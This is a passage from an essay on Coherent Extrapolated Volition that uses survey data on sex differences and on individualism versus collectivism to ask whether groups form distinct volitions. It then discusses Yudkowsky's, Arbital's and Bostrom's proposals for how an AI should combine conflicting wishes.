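The differences are larger on questions about sex and romance. *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox* (Herlitz, Hönig and colleagues, 2024) reviewed results from 54 articles and re-analysed 27 other large studies and meta-analyses. Men valued a partner's looks more than women did, by 0.55 standard deviations, while women cared more about a partner's earning capacity. Men also scored 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations higher on measures such as sex drive, interest in casual sex and use of pornography.

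The table compares these figures with some of the others, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

| What people rated or reported | Sex with the higher average | Difference (*d*) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism (Falk and Hermle) | Women | 0.11 | 96% |
| Willingness to take risks (Falk and Hermle) | Men | 0.17 | 93% |
| Care, second sample (Atari and colleagues) | Women | 0.27 | 89% |
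| Power as a value (Schwartz and Rubel) | Men | 0.32 | 87% |
| Care, website visitors (Atari and colleagues) | Women | 0.45 | 82% |
| Importance of a partner's looks (Herlitz and colleagues) | Men | 0.55 | 78% |
| Largest difference in sexual behaviour (Herlitz and colleagues) | Men | 0.74 | 71% |

Even in the last row, a randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man about 30% of the time. Men and women also want mostly the same things in a partner. When David Buss and colleagues surveyed people in 37 cultures in the 1980s, both sexes ranked mutual attraction first, followed by a dependable character, emotional maturity and a pleasant disposition. Both ranked looks and money lower.

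Some of the remaining differences may depend on circumstances. A woman who can't own property or get a well-paid job has a practical reason to marry a man with money, whatever she feels about money itself. Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2021) reported in *Sex differences in human mate preferences vary across sex ratios* that the differences also vary with the number of men available for each woman. If an AI made everyone rich, the practical reason would disappear. A preference for a husband who is richer than *other men* would remain because it is positional, and growing wealth couldn't satisfy every woman who had it.

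### Young men and young women

Politics seems to contradict this picture of small differences. In January 2024 John Burn-Murdoch reported in the *Financial Times* that American women under 30 had become about 30 percentage points more liberal than men of the same age. He found similar gaps in Germany and Britain. The American figure compares women and men on the share of liberals minus the share of conservatives, so a 30-point gap could mean that the share of liberals is 15 points higher among women and the share of conservatives is 15 points lower.

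South Korea has one of the widest political gaps between young men and young women. According to the broadcasters' exit poll for the June 2025 presidential election, about 74% of men under 30 voted for one of the two main conservative candidates, compared with 36% of women under 30. At those rates, two young men chosen at random would have voted for different sides 38% of the time, two young women 46% of the time, and a young man and a young woman 57% of the time. This division is much larger than any in the surveys of values.

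But men and women in general aren't divided this way. In the same poll, more than 70% of both sexes in their forties voted for the liberal candidate, Lee Jae-myung. Young South Korean men have particular grievances, such as military service that is compulsory only for men, and young women have their own about pay and harassment. A vote also forces people to choose between a few packages of policies, so it can turn modest differences in outlook into opposite choices.

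Young men and women may also be diverging in their views because they no longer hear the same arguments. If they follow different people online, they are much like the residents of Boulder and Colorado Springs, whose views diverged after they talked only to their neighbours. Some of that disagreement would presumably disappear if people had "grown up farther together".

Men and women hardly differ on some questions where one might expect them to clash. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 64% of American women and 61% of American men thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases. Only women can have an abortion, but religion and party predict Americans' opinions about it far better than sex does.

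### Larger gaps in richer countries

For several kinds of preference, men and women differ more where their lives are more alike. Falk and Hermle combined the six differences they measured into one index for each country and found that it correlated at 0.67 with the logarithm of national income per person and at 0.56 with an index of equality between the sexes. Income and equality were each associated with larger differences even after controlling for the other.

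*Cross-National Variation in the Size of Sex Differences in Values* (Schwartz and Rubel-Lifschitz, 2009) found the same for several basic values, using 25 national samples and students from 68 countries. Atari and colleagues found it for moral judgements. But the pattern isn't universal. In the studies that Herlitz and colleagues reviewed, sex differences in personality were larger in countries with better living conditions, but differences in partner preferences and sexual behaviour were smaller. Herlitz and colleagues found no consistent pattern for morality, but they searched for studies before Atari's was published.

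The result for partner preferences is also disputed. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Are Sex Differences in Preferences for Physical Attractiveness and Good Earning Capacity*, tried to replicate it with 3,073 people from 36 countries. Women still cared more about earnings and men more about looks, but there was little evidence that equality made these differences smaller.

Falk and Hermle compared two of several rival explanations for the larger gaps. If people learn their preferences from the roles society gives them, the sexes should become more alike as their roles do. If people need money and freedom before they can act on what they care about, differences that poverty had hidden should appear as countries grow richer and more equal. Their data fit the second explanation better. Schwartz and Rubel-Lifschitz similarly argued that equality lets each sex pursue what it inherently cares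 about.

A correlation across countries can't establish this, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways. Matthias Doepke, an economist not involved in the research, told Scientific American that he expected neither account alone to summarise the data well (*When Times Are Good, the Gender Gap Grows*). Cerioli and Formozov (2024) reproduced the main results but thought that several methodological choices needed re-examining (*More on the Influence of Gender Equality on Gender Differences in Economic Preferences*).

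Another possibility is that people in different countries compare themselves with different people. For *Culture, Gender, and the Self* (2007), Guimond, Branscombe and colleagues asked 950 students in France, Belgium, the Netherlands, the United States and Malaysia to rate their own characters on a seven-point scale. They told some students to compare themselves with their own sex and some with the other sex, and gave some no instruction about comparison.

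Among the Western students, men and women differed a great deal when they compared themselves with the other sex. Women rated themselves at 5.4 on being caring and attached to other people, and men at 4.5. When students compared themselves with their own sex, women averaged 5.2 and men 5.1. In Malaysia, men and women did not differ on this trait under any of the instructions. Guimond and colleagues concluded that people in less hierarchical societies find it more natural to compare themselves with the other sex, and then describe themselves according to the stereotype of their own sex.

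Part of this result could come from whom people compare themselves with when they rate themselves. If people rated their height against others of their own sex, men and women would come out equally tall on average. Comparisons with one's own sex can therefore hide a real difference, and comparisons with the other sex can exaggerate one. Guimond and colleagues cite earlier experiments as evidence that people's view of themselves really changed, but the sexes in Malaysia may still differ more than their answers suggest.

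People's tendency to compare themselves with others can't easily explain the results for choices with definite stakes. In some questions, Falk and Hermle had people choose between a fixed payment and a lottery, which requires no such comparison. The differences between men and women on these questions grew with national income almost exactly as much as the differences in self-description did. Careless or confused answers could still have some effect, since they make groups look more alike and may be more common where fewer people have been to school.

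Prati and Stefani (2023), in *Under what conditions do gender differences exist in power and achievement values?*, questioned whether men inherently care more about power and success. In data from 89,565 people in 60 countries, the differences vanished or reversed among people with egalitarian beliefs about the roles of men and women. This is compatible with the comparison between countries, because the gap between men and women could be smaller among egalitarian Swedes than among traditional Swedes, but larger in both groups than among Egyptians. The finding also doesn't show that egalitarian beliefs cause the change, because ambitious women have good reason to reject the idea that men should have the best jobs.

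### Would extrapolation widen the gaps?

If prosperity reveals differences between men and women that hardship had hidden, an extrapolation might reveal more of them, because people whose needs an AI had met would not have to choose a job, a spouse or a belief out of necessity. If the other explanations are right, the differences could shrink. People who knew they had copied a stereotype might drop it, and men who knew what it is like to be pregnant, or to be afraid of walking home at night, might give more weight to women's wishes about both.

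Growing up together could make men and women more alike or more different. It would let them learn from each other, but it would also encourage the comparisons that made Western students describe themselves as more different. An extrapolation would need to separate what people care about from how they describe themselves when comparing themselves with the other sex.

As Schwartz and Rubel-Lifschitz expected, they found that in countries with greater gender equality, both sexes care more about benevolence, universalism and self-direction, and less about power, achievement and security. So men and women move in the same direction even when the distance between them grows, as Canada and Hong Kong did on homosexuality. An AI that extrapolated the volitions of both sexes could find them further apart than they are now, but with some of the same demands abandoned by both.

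Wishes about partners may be less stable than values. The friend who had told Yudkowsky that he wanted to spend a million years with catgirls changed his mind within two years. People can also want their desires to change. A husband who wants sex four times a week and a wife who wants it twice might both like to want it three times, which is the kind of small change Yudkowsky proposed. But each might instead want only the other to change, and more knowledge wouldn't settle which of them should.

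The gaps between men and women in general values are so small that even a large increase would leave them modest. If extrapolation tripled the typical difference from 0.15 to 0.45, about 95% of the variation would still lie within each sex. Men and women could form two blocs only if extrapolation also made members of each sex agree with one another.

### Applying the three tests

As far as present values can show, men and women do not have two coherent volitions about how the world should be. Members of each sex disagree too much about general values to share a volition, and the difference between the sexes is small, though large samples can detect it. If exactly half of all men would support some policy, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations means that about 56% of women would. An AI that consulted only one sex would therefore usually reach the same decision as one that consulted both,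 except where opinion was already close to even.

Men and women differ far more in the sex of the partners they want than in anything in the table. Most men want women and most women want men, so on this question each sex does largely agree within itself and differ from the other. But this difference makes the sexes compatible. Men's shared preference causes conflict mainly between men, who may want the same woman, just as Fred and Sally wanted the same diamond.

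People within each sex disagree widely about their other preferences for partners. For example, sex accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how much people care about a partner's looks. Most of these preferences also don't require a collective decision, because people can choose their own partners, as long as the partners can choose too.

A few rules would have to apply to everyone, such as one on whether anybody may create a conscious being designed to love its owner. Men might favour allowing this more often than women. Suppose the gap were as large as the largest difference in sexual behaviour, 0.74 standard deviations, and 30% of women were in favour. About 59% of men would then be in favour. The average man and the average woman would be on opposite sides, but men would be too divided to have a shared volition on the question.

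## Do individualists and collectivists form two coherent volitions?

Unlike men and women, individualists and collectivists are defined by differing opinions about something that affects how people live together, so they seem more likely to form two blocs. But the words have a psychological and a political sense. In psychology, individualists think of themselves mainly as independent persons, and collectivists think of themselves mainly as members of a family or another group to which they owe duties. In politics, individualists hold that a group is rarely or never justified in overriding a person's choices, and collectivists hold that it often is.

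A person can be a collectivist in the psychological sense and an individualist in the political one, or the reverse. For example, a farmer may live with three generations of relatives, give them most of his income and believe the national government is robbing him. A software engineer may live alone, see her parents once a year and vote for high taxes and compulsory national service. How close a country's people are to their families is therefore weak evidence of how much power they would give a government or an AI.

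### How psychologists measure the difference

In *Culture and the Self* (1991), Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued that many Asian cultures see people as fundamentally connected and encourage them to attend to others and fit in, whereas Americans try to stay independent and to discover and express what is unique about themselves.

In a 1980 book, Geert Hofstede ranked countries on a single scale from collectivism to individualism, using a survey of one multinational company's employees in 39 nations. He compared, for example, how much workers valued personal time and choice with how much they valued job security and training. He warned that a country's score could not explain how any individual behaves, and that his results reflected the 1970s. Japanese workers had moved towards individualism between two rounds of his survey. Many researchers have still used his scores as a stand-in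 for the outlook of individuals.

Others use questionnaires. Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002), in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, found 27 different ones. Most of the individualism scales had questions about personal independence, and most of the collectivism scales had questions about duty to one's group. Many people would agree with both a typical individualist statement, such as that one likes one's privacy, and a typical collectivist one, such as that one would help a relative in financial trouble.

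They then combined 50 studies that compared Americans (and a few Canadians) with people in other countries. The table gives some of the differences, measured in standard deviations. A plus sign means the Americans scored higher.

| Americans compared with people in | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | +0.25 | +0.06 |
| Korea | +0.39 | −0.06 |
| Hong Kong | +0.66 | −0.18 |
| India | +0.29 | −0.56 |
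| China | +0.46 | −0.66 |
| Taiwan | +0.77 | −1.06 |

Individualism and collectivism are not simply opposites, or the two numbers in each row would be about the same size. Oyserman and colleagues concluded that European Americans were no less collectivistic than Japanese or Koreans, whom psychologists most often contrast with them. Puerto Ricans were more individualistic than mainland Americans. Within the United States, European Americans were no more individualistic than African Americans or Latinos. Even the largest gap in the table, between the United States and Taiwan on collectivism, would leave about 78% of the variation within the two countries rather than between them.

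The results for Japan depended heavily on what the researchers asked. When an individualism scale included questions about being unique, Americans scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than the Japanese. When it didn't, the Japanese scored 0.66 higher. The Japanese scored as more collectivistic only on scales that asked whether people liked working in groups and did not ask whether they tried to keep their group in harmony. If an AI used questions like these to sort people into two camps, changing a few items would move many of them to the other camp.

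The real differences could be larger than those in the table. More than 80% of the studies used university students, who may differ less across countries than older people do. And a Chinese student who is slightly more independent than her classmates may call herself very independent, because she compares herself with them rather than with Americans.

Some experiments try to bring out an individualist or collectivist outlook by having participants read a short paragraph and circle either words like "I" and "me" or words like "we" and "us". Circling "I" makes people think of themselves more as separate individuals, while circling "we" makes them think more of the groups they belong to. Psychologists have failed to replicate many experiments of this general type, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if circling pronouns can change which outlook comes to mind, most people must have both.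 Extrapolating their volitions would then require resolving a conflict within each person before we could tell whether the two groups conflict.

### Can one person be both?

Taras, Sarala and colleagues (2013), in *Opposite Ends of the Same Stick?*, tested whether individualism and collectivism are opposites or separate traits. They had results from 149 publications and original answers from 24,514 people, who had filled in one of six questionnaires that score the two separately. The two scores should have a strong negative correlation if the traits are opposites, and a correlation near zero if they are separate.

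In the original answers, four of the six questionnaires gave correlations near zero between the two outlooks among individuals. A fifth, by Harry Triandis, gave a clearly negative one, partly because five-sixths of its items came in contrasting pairs, so anyone who agreed with one statement would naturally reject its partner. The two outlooks were also closer to opposites in Asian samples than in Western ones. The same was true when the researchers compared the averages of groups or nations instead of individuals, although they had much less data for those comparisons.

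Two traits can be uncorrelated among people within each country but negatively correlated across countries. Suppose four people in one country score 6 or 8 on individualism and 2 or 4 on collectivism, in every combination. In another country, four people score 2 or 4 on individualism and 6 or 8 on collectivism, also in every combination. Within either country, a person's individualism score doesn't predict their collectivism score. Yet the first country averages 7 on individualism and 3 on collectivism, and the second averages 3 and 7. Someone who saw only the averages would think that being more individualist meant being less collectivist.

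If the traits are independent among individuals, an AI can't divide humanity into individualists and collectivists. Suppose it split people into high and low at the median of each trait. A quarter of people would be high on both and a quarter low on both, so half of humanity would belong to neither group.

Taras and colleagues also doubted that the questionnaires measure what they are supposed to. Items that should have gone together often didn't, and small changes in method could turn a negative correlation into a positive one. They suggested that the distinction might be empty despite its popularity. If the questionnaires are faulty, the failure to find two camps is weak evidence that there are none, but the many studies using the distinction also give little support to the idea that the camps exist.

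One response is to stop treating independence as a single thing. Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the 'East-West' dichotomy*, surveyed 2,924 students in 16 nations and then 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. They distinguished seven ways in which people can be independent or interdependent:

- seeing oneself as different from other people or as similar to them
- feeling separate from those one is close to or connected with them
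- making one's own decisions or being open to others' influence
- relying on oneself or on others
- saying what one thinks or keeping the peace
- putting one's own interests first or being committed to others
- behaving the same way everywhere or adapting to the situation

Cultures combined these in many ways. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Beyond East and West Differences*, a textbook that summarises the results, Western samples scored below average on self-reliance and consistency but high on commitment to others. The poorest samples put the most weight on self-interest. Latin Americans resembled Westerners in wanting to be different and to express themselves. Dividing people into an individualist West and a collectivist East would therefore misclassify many of them.

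### Two clans and one valley

Even if a questionnaire perfectly identified the people who put their group first, those people might not want the same thing. Tomas and Idris belong to neighbouring clans of herders. Each respects his clan's elders, avoids quarrels within the clan and would give up his own comfort for it, so the two men would give the same answers to the questionnaire. But both clans claim the same valley, and each man wants his own clan to have it.

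Their wishes match in the way Fred's and Sally's wishes for the diamond do, with "my clan" in place of "me". Loyalty can make this sort of conflict worse. Suppose the valley would feed 100 more cattle, which a clan would share equally among its 50 families. Ten men could seize the valley, but each would expect to lose five cattle in the fighting. A man who cared only about his own family would stay at home, because he would gain two cattle and lose five. A man who counted the whole clan's gains and losses as his own would fight, because the clan would gain 100 cattle and lose 50.

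Rivalry is also inherent in collectivism. Hofstede defines collectivism partly by a distinction between the groups people belong to and everyone else, and by the absolute loyalty people owe their own group. Researchers disagree about which groups count. Some treat loyalty to family as the core of collectivism, while others think it is separate. A mother who sends her son to war for the nation puts a group first, and so does one who hides her son for the sake of the family.

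Extrapolation might lead Tomas and Idris to agree. An AI could find enough pasture for both clans, though that wouldn't help if each clan wanted the valley because its ancestors are buried there. If the two men had grown up together, they might think of the two clans as one. If extrapolation went far enough, each would regard all of humanity as his group. But then they would agree with anyone else who cares about everybody, so their volition would no longer be distinct.

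Individualists have a different difficulty, which is that their aims differ. One wants to climb mountains, another to compose operas, and a third to make money. They can all be satisfied if nobody interferes with anybody else, and a rule of non-interference might be all they want from an AI. Yudkowsky guessed that a CEV would set only a few background rules, so agreement on such a rule would matter a lot, even without a common aim.

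But people can value their own independence without valuing everyone's. Triandis and others distinguish individualists who want people to be independent equals from those who want to compete and win, and who accept inequality as the result. The opera composer may want everybody to be free, while the businessman may want freedom for himself and obedience from his staff. You couldn't tell them apart by asking whether they like privacy or doing their own thing.

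### Agreement about how to run a society

Someone could reply that Tomas and Idris agree about how society should work, even if they disagree about who gets the valley. Both think the young should obey their elders, families should have a say in marriages, and people should not leave their clan. The composer rejects all of this. On this view, collectivists share a volition about the form of society, and conflicts over land are a detail. The reply has some force, because conformity is one of the few values on which countries clearly differ.

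The agreement becomes less useful when it is unclear who belongs to which clan. Suppose Idris's daughter marries Tomas's son, and both clans claim the children. The two men agree that a clan should govern its own members, but that doesn't settle which clan the children belong to. Two religions can have the same problem with a convert if each counts him as a believer and teaches that believers must obey. Collectivists could adopt further rules, for example that children belong to their father's clan, but a person's collectivism doesn't determine which rule they would accept.

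Tomas could also be devoted to his clan and still think that his daughter should be free to leave it. Whether the clan may stop her is a political question about what a group can force on a person. Yudkowsky discussed this question with a critic of his proposal.

### The libertarian's objection

The 2004 paper includes an exchange with a reader, Christian Rovner, whom two passages had made uncomfortable. In one, Yudkowsky considered that he might turn out to be among the 5% of people whose philosophies lead to pure libertarianism, after he had thrown away his one chance to free humanity. He accepted that risk as better than everyone being dead. In the other, he admitted that a selfish majority might exclude a kinder minority.

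Yudkowsky suggested that Rovner was uncomfortable because he believed in rights that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could only learn about such rights from the people who believe in them, and asked whether Rovner would want a small minority to have power over *him* in the name of a right he didn't recognise. Rovner answered that he would give them power only over themselves. He decided that he must be a pure libertarian, and that he was worried about coercion, because a collective volition could bind people who had never agreed to it.

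Rovner added that he was not imposing libertarianism on anyone, since libertarianism is about not imposing one's will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. A programmer who builds an AI that can never act on a collective decision has chosen libertarianism for everybody, including people who would have rejected it. Rovner said he thought he understood, but that it still felt uncomfortable.

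Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI should start by asking what humanity wants together, because people could still change to a system based on individuals later. The AI might learn that people want each person to govern themselves, and could then replace itself with a system that lets them. An AI that starts by carrying out each person's separate wishes gives people no way to replace the whole system together, so any mistake its programmers made about how to divide the world between individuals, or about who counts as one, would last forever. Yudkowsky said he would support starting with individuals if it were possible to change only from an individual system to a collective one.

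Yudkowsky used infants to illustrate such a mistake. A six-month-old has no wish to grow into a human adult. Its parents and, in a manner of speaking, its genes expect that of it. An AI that extrapolated the baby's volition alone might give it ever greater powers to pursue what an infant wants. The baby would then never become a human adult, and its parents could not prevent this. He allowed that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with this outcome, but he did not want to settle the question permanently before anyone had thought about it.

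He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to propose a starting procedure that allows coercion, even given his own argument. The only safeguard he could offer Rovner was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI but not change what it did.

### Does the door open only one way?

People who start with individual rule can still make many decisions together. A million of them could sign a contract to obey a parliament, and the AI could enforce it. But they could not bind anyone who refused to sign, and changing the rules that everybody lives under would require unanimous consent. If each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, about 8,000 would refuse, so in practice individual rule prevents collective decisions that have to cover everyone.

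A designer could add a clause that lets 95% of people amend the rules. But the other 5% could then be bound without their consent, so the system would be a collective one with a high threshold. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore true almost by definition, and a libertarian can accept it and draw the opposite conclusion. The power to revise the system protects people from the programmers' mistakes, but it also lets a majority interfere with the minority.

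A collective start might also never lead to individual rule. Libertarians who make up 5% of humanity can't bring about the change by themselves, and people who benefit from making decisions for others have a reason to keep doing so. Yudkowsky wrote that if he was wrong about infants, the majority of extrapolated volitions would correct him "with no harm done". That would be true only if the majority came to agree with the libertarians before the AI had done anything it could not undo.

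A collective start can also produce permanent arrangements. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity's first decision might be to impose a set of rights on every later system, perhaps even if people changed their minds. The selfish majority that worried Rovner could exclude the minority from every future decision, leaving it no vote with which to reverse the exclusion. The programmers choose what becomes permanent under an individual start, while extrapolated humanity chooses under a collective one, and nobody knows beforehand what it would choose. Which start is safer depends on whether the programmers' mistakes or other people's wishes are more dangerous.

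Neither starting point is neutral, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in the paper: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." His advice to Rovner not to choose for humankind therefore applies to him too. He can answer that a collective starting point leaves more of the choice to other people, but a libertarian would say that those people have no right to make it.

### Whether to combine volitions at all

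Suppose that after extrapolation nearly everyone would want ageing to end, but a few monks would want to grow old and die. A libertarian and her opponent both want ageing to end for themselves, and they may agree about exactly how many people want each outcome. They still disagree about whether the AI should be allowed to end ageing for the monks.

Knowing more about people's volitions would not settle this dispute. The dispute would not matter in practice if the monks came to want what everybody else wants, because nobody would be bound against their will. But if 95% of people agree, the question is as serious as ever for the other 5%. Surveys of how similar people's values are can show how often the question would arise, but not how to answer it. The question also has to be answered before choosing a voting rule, because the libertarian objects to a fair vote as much as to an unfair one.

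Refusing to combine volitions is hard, however, when people's actions affect each other. The monks can grow old in their monastery without affecting anyone else, but smoke from one person's fire drifts into a neighbour's garden. An AI that enforces non-interference needs a single answer to whether that counts as interference. Libertarians disagree about where one person's rights end. Some hold that the first person to use unowned land may keep it, while left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner hold that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. If a superintelligence opens up other galaxies, this disagreement will apply to most of the property in the universe. Either the programmers or humanity as a whole will have to settle it.

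### Which of these groups has a volition of its own?

In the psychological sense, neither individualists nor collectivists pass the tests for a sub-volition. Members of each group don't agree on enough, since loyal people may belong to rival clans and independent people have different aims. Each group also overlaps heavily with outsiders, and many people hold both outlooks. A family that eats, works and prays together can live next door to someone who prefers to be alone, so most differences between the two groups need no common rule. The exceptions mainly concern children and people who want to leave.

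Political collectivists differ from libertarians in a way that affects what an AI should do, but they disagree with one another too much to form one coherent volition. A nationalist, a communist and a theocrat all think a collective may override a person, but each has a different collective in mind. All three might reject CEV, because it could let humanity as a whole overrule the nation, the working class or the faithful.

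Libertarians come closest to having a volition of their own. They agree that nobody may bind a person without consent, while most other people accept some taxes and laws that they never agreed to. An AI can't follow both views. But libertarians share this principle by definition, and it doesn't settle their disagreements about land, infants and smoke. Some might also give it up after extrapolation.

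Yudkowsky told Rovner that he had once been a libertarian who would have ruled out even the smallest touch without consent. "I learned more, thought longer, and now I'm not sure," he wrote, which is close to how he defines extrapolation. His doubts can't show where other libertarians would end up, and someone who had moved towards libertarianism could describe the change in the same way.

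## What should a collective volition do where people conflict?

An AI that combines people's volitions needs a rule for when they conflict. A majority vote would let 51% of humanity do whatever it liked to the other 49%. In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky proposed rules that also depend on how strongly people wish for something and how settled their wishes are. He began to doubt these rules before he finished the paper.

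### Strength, settledness and numbers

Suppose an AI could end everybody's need for sleep. Of 100 people, 60 mildly like the idea but are muddled about it, because they want the extra hours but would also complain about losing their dreams. Ten people firmly and consistently oppose it, and the other 30 don't care. In a vote, the idea would pass 60 to 10.

Under Yudkowsky's rules, a wish gains coherence as more people actively share it, and as they support it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It loses coherence as more people actively oppose it, though muddled opposition counts for less. He gave no formula, but a simple one would multiply the number of people on each side by how much they care and how consistent they are. If the 60 supporters each score 1 for caring and 0.5 for consistency, their total is 30. If the ten opponents each score 5 for caring and 1 for consistency,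 their total is 50, so the AI does not change sleep.

The rules also require less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about, and how much agreement is needed depends on how specific the outcome is. A fairly small group could stop the AI from causing one particular disaster, because that rules out only a narrow slice of the possible futures. The AI could even heed a warning from people's distant future selves, whose reasons nobody today would understand. Making everyone live in one particular kind of city would need very wide agreement, because it would steer humanity into a narrow slice.

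This caution makes sense when doing nothing is harmless. But if 10% of people firmly believed humans should grow old and die, and 60% had a confused wish to live, everyone would stay mortal under the same scores unless the AI could treat each person separately. It can also be unclear which side wants to prevent something. Ending ageing would greatly change human life, but it would also prevent billions of deaths.

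### Why Yudkowsky demoted the rules

Yudkowsky decided that these rules suited a pleasant world better than an AI's starting procedure, which is meant to find out what humanity would like to replace that procedure with. He worried that the rules would be too hard to repeal. Suppose 85 people out of 100 would replace them with something better, and the other 15 care six times as much about keeping them. Weighted by how much they care, the supporters of change score 85 and the opponents score 90, so the old rules survive. The programmers' first guess could then last forever. Yudkowsky was happy for people to compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules, because they could hardly abolish a requirement to compromise if that requirement applied to abolishing it. He wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the whole procedure, and would keep the earlier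 rules at the start only if they didn't interfere with this.

The difficulty is that a procedure a large majority can rewrite doesn't protect anyone from that majority.

### The 80% and the 20%

In Yudkowsky's example, 80% of people are selfish and 20% are kind, and the selfish majority might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. Suppose each selfish person wants this freedom with a strength of 1, though few of them would use it, and each kind person wants to stop it with a strength of 5. Among 100 people, the total is 80 for allowing it and 100 against, so the original rules would block it.

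If the majority can rewrite the procedure, it can first vote to ignore how strongly people feel, or to leave the minority out. Yudkowsky also mentioned that the majority might make sure the other 20% grew up selfish too. The AI would then find no opposition to the torture, because it would have removed the people who objected.

Selfish people might still hesitate to exclude anyone. If 80% of the remaining voters expelled the rest in each round, only 41% of the original population would have a vote after four rounds. Someone who couldn't be sure of staying in the winning group would have a selfish reason to oppose the first expulsion. But extrapolated people might know who would be expelled next. Self-interest also wouldn't protect the beings in the torture example, since the people who vote on whether to create them will never be among them.

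Yudkowsky refused to add a clause against such outcomes. He thought it would complicate the procedure, make a mistake more likely, and might forbid something that made more sense than the programmers realised. The programmers could stop the AI but not adjust its goals: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If they stopped it, they could start again from an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or from an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people.

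He suggested a limit of about three attempts. Choosing among three futures gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence, where one bit is a yes-or-no choice. He thought that someone who looked through sixteen futures, which would give them 4 bits, would be either incompetent or picking a favourite.

A reader also asked whether the AI should listen more to unusually wise people. Yudkowsky replied that programmers who defined wisdom themselves would be taking over the world by proxy. A majority of extrapolated people could still decide to give the wise more weight, though he strongly disliked the idea.

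### Letting the builders check the result

Arbital later described a harder version, the "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90% of people, after extrapolation, would allow artificial people to be owned as slaves, provided that they themselves were among the owners. They would also enjoy their power enough to outweigh even strong objections from the minority. If each of 90 supporters cares by 2 units and each of 10 opponents by 10, the majority wins by 180 to 100, so weighting wishes by strength of feeling no longer prevents the slavery.

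The proposed remedy has several stages:

1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone alive.
2. It works out the CEV of the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and uses this only to accept or reject the first result.
3. If the contributors' CEV accepts, the AI carries out everyone's CEV.
4. If it rejects, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of a volition that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
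5. The contributors' CEV accepts or rejects this fallback. If it rejects the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely.

The AI would extrapolate people as if they weren't worried about the check, so that they couldn't adjust their wishes to pass it. It would also assess whether everyone's CEV is too horrible to allow, ignoring any contributors' hopes that the fallback would suit them better.

Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice. People who think the powerful may ignore others can hardly complain when those with power over the AI ignore them. The contributors also can't design the future in detail, because their two votes only select one of three results. This gives them at most 1.6 bits of influence, the amount Yudkowsky allowed in 2004.

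But the check works only if the contributors are kinder than most people. If they would also like to own slaves, they will accept the majority's future. The argument from poetic justice is also weaker against someone who would abuse power but thinks that nobody should have it. He might support equal votes because he doesn't trust himself. But he could be glad that the AI left out his tyrannical side if he wishes he didn't have one.

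The hardest question is who counts as "others". A man might treat every human generously but every artificial person as property. If "others" means only humans, the fallback keeps his wishes and artificial people remain enslaved. If it includes artificial people, the programmers have already settled the question that divided humanity. Similarly, a persecutor who tortures heretics to save their souls could claim to care about their welfare. The fallback is therefore easier to defend as an emergency measure than as an impartial way to settle moral disputes.

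### Why should every living person count equally?

The Arbital reader who doubted that abundance would end conflict also questioned Arbital's starting point, which gives everyone alive equal weight. Someone else might propose including every creature whose volition an AI could extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, or the people who would have lived in future generations. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence.

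The reader pointed out that if the aim is to stop people fighting over AI, it would seem natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to resist. But giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. A dictator who wanted to be fair could divide the world's resources equally or leave them where they are, and people would have reasonable objections to either.

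Yudkowsky's test for such proposals was that they should not name any particular person. Dennis thinks he should own the world, but other people have no reason to accept a rule that names him. The test rules out Dennis's idea, but it allows both "count people by their influence" and "count everyone who has ever lived".

Arbital argues that living people are a simple group to agree on when choosing whose volitions to extrapolate, and that they could vote to include others later. Including too many at the start might be harder to undo. If the AI extrapolated the volitions of all mammals and the other species outvoted humans, humans could not vote them out.

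Arbital concedes that the same caution could justify starting with only the project's contributors. It replies that other living people might get angry at being left out, whereas animals and the dead would not. But Arbital would also include babies and uncontacted tribes, who can't object to an AI project, partly because they will live in the resulting future and ignoring them would be unkind. Animals will live in that future too. Giving living humans equal weight therefore rests on a moral judgement as well as on convenience. Anyone left out would also depend on the goodwill of those included, which a selfish majority would lack.

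### Bargaining in an imaginary parliament

A minority might do better by bargaining than by voting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which delegates negotiate on behalf of the theories. Arbital adapted the idea to CEV, with delegates who represent people. A delegate who cares intensely about one question, such as the treatment of animals, can make concessions on other questions in exchange for support on that one.

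The delegates must negotiate as if the AI would decide by drawing one vote at random, although it would really choose the option with the most votes. This stops a 51% majority from ignoring everybody else, because each group would expect that if talks failed, its chance of getting its way would equal its share of the votes.

Suppose the selfish 80% and the kind 20% score three possible futures as follows.

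| Future | Score for the selfish 80% | Score for the kind 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish people decide everything and allow torture | 10 | −10 |
| Selfish people decide everything except that torture is illegal | 9.5 | 0 |
| Kind people decide everything | 5 | 10 |

Without a deal, the selfish people expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, and the kind people expect 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 10 = −6. Both groups do better by agreeing to ban torture, even though the selfish people don't care about its victims.

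The kind people get the ban because the majority fears what would happen if a kind person's vote were drawn. Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that the same fear gives enormous power to anyone who wants to hurt others.

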